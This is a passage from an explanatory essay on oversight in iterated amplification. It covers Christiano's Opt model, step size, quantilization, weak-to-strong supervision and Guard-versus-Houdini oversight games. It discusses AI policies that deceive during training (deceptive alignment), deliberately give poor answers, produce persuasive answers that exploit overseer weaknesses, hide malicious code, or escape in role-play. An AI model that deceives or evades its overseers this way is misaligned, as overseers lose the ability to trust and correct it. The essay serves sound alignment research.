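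There is also a strong case for keeping an old policy when the new one is better at some things and worse at others. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) compared 16 evolved agents with the agents they started from, using eight attempts at each task. Eight became more consistent and could solve more of the tasks, but four improved on one measure and declined on the other, and three got worse on both. For those three, the best policy in the archive was the one the search started with.

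## Why does oversight favour small steps, and what does a wider search put at risk?

A wider search gives an overseer more policies to choose from, but she also has to judge policies that are less like any she has judged before. In iterated amplification, copies of the current policy help her judge them. In *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, paulfchristiano (2019) asked whether anything like this could work if the search were powerful enough to reach any policy in one step.

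### A perfect search

Christiano imagines a magic box called Opt. Given a program U that scores every string of n bits, Opt returns the string with the highest score. This takes only n times as much computation as scoring one string. With n = 300, that is equivalent to 300 evaluations, whereas trying every string would take 2³⁰⁰. A string can encode a program, so Opt can search for policies too. He thinks the box is vaguely similar to modern machine learning but easier to analyse.

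Two calls to Opt are enough to build a capable and dangerous system. We collect data from many sensors, one of which records a reward. The first call finds a program that predicts the data, and the second finds a policy that earns a high reward by interacting with that program. Over a long period, such a policy might acquire influence in the world to secure its reward. Christiano wanted a safe system that could do just as much with little extra computation, or at worst a constant factor more.

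Iterated amplification doesn't fit this model well because it has no single objective to give Opt. The score for each new policy depends on the previous policy, so every round needs a new U and another call. An overseer could try to make just one call, asking for a policy that gives the same answers as its own amplification. But as with HCH, there may be many such policies, some of them bad, and Opt could return any of them.

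Christiano suggested one way to make a sequence of calls affordable. Suppose many copies of an n/2-bit policy oversee the training of an n-bit policy, copies of an n/4-bit policy oversee the training of the n/2-bit one, and so on. If the cost of each level is proportional to its number of bits, the total is less than

1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2

times the cost of the top level. For example, eleven levels that double from 1 bit to 1,024 bits add up to 2,047 bits.

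Increasing policy size in smaller steps takes more compute. If each overseer's policy has a fraction r of the bits of the policy it oversees, the total compute approaches 1/(1 − r) times that of the top level. That is 10 times for r = 0.9 and 100 times for r = 0.99, so a system that grows this gradually would struggle to compete with the two-call design. Christiano thought a solution would more likely avoid amplification altogether.

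### Letting the current policy judge the next

Local search avoids the extra calls. Training always has a current policy, so the overseer can use copies of it to score a small change, make the change, and continue with the updated policy. Christiano noted that the overseer doesn't even need to keep separate levels of agent.

The commenter Wei Dai saw a problem with this. The policy now does the task and also helps to evaluate answers, so an update that makes it better at the task could make it a worse evaluator. That worse evaluator would then score the next update.

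In reply, Christiano proposed training on a mixture, weighted about half towards the task and half towards the subtasks that come up during evaluation. For instance, a policy that designs transit systems would also practise checking the passenger forecasts in a design. He accepted that the policy might sometimes get worse at one of its jobs, since training optimises only the weighted total.

Suppose a policy scores 70 on the task and 80 on evaluation, and an update changes both scores to 76. The average rises from 75 to 76, so training favours the update even though it makes the policy a worse evaluator. Five such updates would lower the evaluation score by 20 points. The policy also helps to produce these scores, so they may understate the decline.

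Christiano conceded two difficulties. First, the evaluation subtasks keep changing. When the policy starts to propose new kinds of transit system, the evaluator gets questions it hasn't been trained on. Second, doing both the task and the evaluation must not be much harder than doing the task alone. Otherwise, a competitor who trains only on the task will get a better policy from the same resources.

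He also doubted that local search was very different from Opt. A single local step is much like generating several options and picking the best, so he would be surprised if researchers could make local search safe but couldn't make picking the best of many options safe. He still thought local search was reasonably likely to be easier to make safe, and suggested that its long sequence of steps might help.

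### How a long search finds the overseer's mistakes

The number of answers the overseer compares matters if some bad ones can fool her. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is worthless but so persuasive that she gives it the highest score. If she compares 100 random answers, the chance that they include such an answer is only 0.1%. The chance rises to 63% with 100,000 answers and to over 99.99% with a million, and Opt would return such an answer every time.

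Small steps don't remove this problem. A local search that takes 10,000 steps and compares 100 answers at each step also examines a million answers. In response to *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019), Wei Dai argued that if the amplified overseer has a weakness, long training will eventually produce an answer that exploits it, and then make that answer more likely.

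William_S agreed, and thought it applied to both training by imitation and reinforcement learning. He hoped that the overseer could examine each answer more thoroughly as the number of answers grew. This works only if a finite amount of checking can expose every misleading answer. The overseer could also reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one. He acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that either approach would work.

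Wei Dai suggested *quantilization*, which means picking at random from the top fraction of answers instead of taking the best. If the overseer picks from the top 1%, no answer can become more than 100 times as likely as it was before. The chance of picking one of the persuasive answers is therefore at most 0.1%, however long the search runs. The drawback is that she usually gets a good answer but not the best one.

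However, this protection wears off over several rounds. If each round trains the policy to reproduce the previous round's selections, the limit rises from 0.1% to 10% in the second round and no longer rules anything out in the third. William_S also worried that a long series of updates could take a policy far from the people whose work it first learned to copy. An overseer may therefore need to limit how far the policy moves in total, as well as the size of each step.

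### Searching for failures

She can also use a powerful search to look for a policy's failures. If a program can score how badly the policy behaves on any input, Opt will find the input on which it behaves worst. If the policy behaves acceptably on that input, it behaves acceptably on all of them.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out that Opt can find the worst input for one policy but can't search for the policy whose worst case is best. To score a candidate, U would have to call Opt to find that candidate's worst input, and the model doesn't allow calls to Opt from inside a program given to Opt. The overseer can still get a policy by some other method, search for an input on which the policy behaves badly, and refuse to run the policy if such an input exists, so the worst outcome is a system that does nothing.

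The commenter Ofer raised the problem of learned optimisers. A search that judges programs only by their results may return a program that itself runs a search. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls such a program a *mesa-optimizer* and points out that its objective may differ from the one its designers used in training. The paper also describes *deceptive alignment*, in which such a program behaves well during training to help it pursue its own objective later. Ofer thought any method that uses Opt to find programs would have to deal with these possibilities.

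Christiano's answer was to use Opt to search for inputs on which the program behaves badly. Ofer objected that a deceptive program would respond to the testing itself. Christiano replied that the search covers every input, so Opt will find any on which the program would behave badly, and if there are none, there is nothing to worry about.

Ofer then questioned whether anyone could write the test. Opt needs a program that recognises bad behaviour on any input, and human researchers who can judge individual cases don't provide one. Christiano hoped to get most of this program from Opt too, perhaps by having the original search return both a policy and functions that help to check it. He added that an overseer with no way to recognise bad behaviour also couldn't give the policy a good objective.

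This is a good answer if we have both Opt and a reliable test. Ordinary training has no Opt, and a local search for bad inputs can miss some. The test also depends on the overseer's judgment, so if a persuasive answer fools her during training, it will probably pass the test too.

### The overseer's advantage

Christiano's condition for a step from A to C is A⁺ ⪰ C, which also means that the overseer and her copies of A do at least as well as C, the policy they are supervising.

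Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, relies on this advantage. The new policy is stronger than A but much weaker than A⁺, so A⁺ can examine the reasoning behind the new policy's answers. Examining every answer thoroughly would take a lot of computation, so the overseer audits answers at random and severely penalises any deception she finds.

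Suppose deception earns the policy 1 point whenever the overseer misses it, and she audits 1% of answers. If an audit always exposes deception, a penalty of more than 99 points makes deception lose points on average. If an audit exposes it only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 199 points. If audits never expose it, no penalty is large enough.

The overseer keeps her advantage if a weaker intermediate policy is chosen. If A⁺ ⪰ B′ and B′ ⪰ B, then A⁺ ⪰ B, so she can supervise B at least as well as B′. A search that ranks distant policies by score alone is riskier, because it could return a policy that outperforms A⁺ on some questions, and she might be unable to tell good answers to those questions from bad ones.

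The condition A⁺ ⪰ C compares only how well the policies do, so the overseer may not understand C even when it holds. Christiano's always-wrong policy W meets the condition, yet it contains information that the overseer has no time to look up. A capable policy that deliberately gave poor answers would meet it too. The condition is also hard to check, because it has to hold in every situation and she can test only some. If she has already examined the current policy, a small change usually leaves her less to check than a distant candidate would.

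Choosing policies by what their descendants achieve makes inspection harder still. It favours any trait that helps later policies score well, even one with no visible effect on the ancestor's own answers. In the Countdown experiments, the useful traits were habits such as checking results. But if an overseer does the scoring, a tendency to develop persuasive answers could also help. She couldn't tell from the descendants' scores alone which kind of trait she had selected.

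### Evidence on the size of steps

An early experiment tested whether a weak model can supervise a much stronger one better through a series of smaller steps. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) had a small model from the GPT-4 family label examples, then trained a larger model on those labels. They measured how much of the performance gap between the two models this training recovered. For example, if the small model scores 60% and the larger one would score 80% when trained on correct labels, the gap is 20 percentage points. A larger model that scores 70% when trained on the small model's labels has recovered half of that gap.

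On chess puzzles, the method recovered over 40% of some small gaps but almost nothing when the smallest models supervised. Burns and colleagues then tried *bootstrapping*, in which the small model trains a slightly larger one, which then trains an even larger one. With two intermediate models, the final model recovered more of the gap, and the improvement was greatest for the largest models.

In preliminary tests on other tasks, the intermediate models helped only slightly with language tasks, and not at all with predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. There was less reason to split up the gap on these tasks, because a wider gap hadn't reduced the proportion recovered. Changing the training method helped much more on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues rewarded the stronger model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, and this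 raised the proportion recovered across the widest gap from about 25% to nearly 80%.

These experiments show that small steps can help when supervision gets worse with distance. But the weak models labelled the examples without help from copies of themselves, so the experiments didn't test amplification. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple bootstrapping wouldn't be enough to align models with what people want when the models are much smarter than their supervisors.

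Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied supervision against an opponent. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something, such as hiding malicious behaviour in a program. Each model received one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. If these ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard wins with probability

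1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

They then considered a chain in which a trusted model guards a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted Guard of the next. The chain succeeds only if every Guard wins, so its chance of success is the product of the Guards' individual chances. Adding steps makes each opponent easier to handle but adds chances to fail.

Which effect is larger depends on whether guarding is easier than escaping. The table below applies their formula to an invented case in which the final model is 400 points stronger than the first in general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings. The head start is a model's Guard rating minus its Houdini rating.

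| Guard's head start | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| 800 | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

With no head start, smaller steps make failure more likely, because even a Guard almost as strong as its opponent loses more than half the time. With a head start, two steps are better than one, but four are worse than two. In iterated amplification, the head start would have to come from the overseer's extra time and many copies.

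Engels and colleagues estimate that, with a 400-point gap in general ability, this kind of oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% with malicious code, and 9.4% in a role-play about an AI system's escape. The rates fall further for stronger systems. In the debate game, stronger models were better judges, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. With malicious code, the attackers' ratings rose faster than the Guards', mainly because stronger models wrote working attacks more often, not because they hid them better.

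These results suggest that the best step size depends on the task and on how strong the overseer is, but the percentages aren't predictions for real oversight. Engels and colleagues note that a simulated escape is very different from a real one, and that their code attacks were simpler than real attacks. They also assume that one failed step ruins the whole chain, although an overseer might discover the failure later.

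### Whether small steps preserve alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that a chain of amplified policies would stay aligned even if every part were aligned. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he argues that a system of well-meaning agents can do things that none of them intends or understands.

Yudkowsky imagines a large number of people who each work for one day and pass messages to one another. They know arithmetic at the start of the day, can learn algebra by the evening, and must together invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks. If they can do this only by following instructions they don't understand, their good intentions can't affect how the system uses the method. Yudkowsky calls this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment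 about a man who follows rules to write replies in Chinese without knowing the language.

Christiano replied that he doesn't assume aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thinks systems become misaligned because some process within them optimises for the wrong thing. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that make them more capable without introducing one, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could still carry out a harmful optimisation, which would put the method "back to square one". He thought they disagreed mainly about whether people can break difficult thinking into small parts, and he wanted to settle this with experiments.

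The evidence on that question is still weak. One commenter on the essay predicted good demonstrations within one or two years, but a reply two years later acknowledged that they hadn't appeared and that progress had been slower than hoped. Neither Ought's failed attempts nor the 2018 puzzles settle it, and Christiano's reply depends on an undemonstrated premise.

Yudkowsky's other main objection is that a search can find a program with hidden behaviour. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test whether it does only that, and doesn't also use the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, since it would do only what that person would do. But Yudkowsky thinks exact imitation would require a dangerously powerful AI system, and he asks how quickly safety declines as the imitation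 gets less exact.

Christiano relies on oversight rather than exact imitation. He wants an overseer who is smarter than the new policy and has some insight into how it works, so that she can notice unwanted side effects. Her advantage comes from amplifying the previous policy, which itself depended on the previous overseer. The risk of failure therefore accumulates over the rounds. Taking smaller steps requires more rounds, so each step has to be more reliable.

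Zhu's FAQ considers a similar worry, that small errors of imitation will add up over a hundred rounds. It answers that imitation only gets each new policy started, and that most of the safety comes from the overseer's fresh checks in every round. If those checks can correct earlier mistakes, the errors don't have to accumulate. But a mistake that has already affected the judgment of the overseer's assistants may also affect the checks meant to find it.
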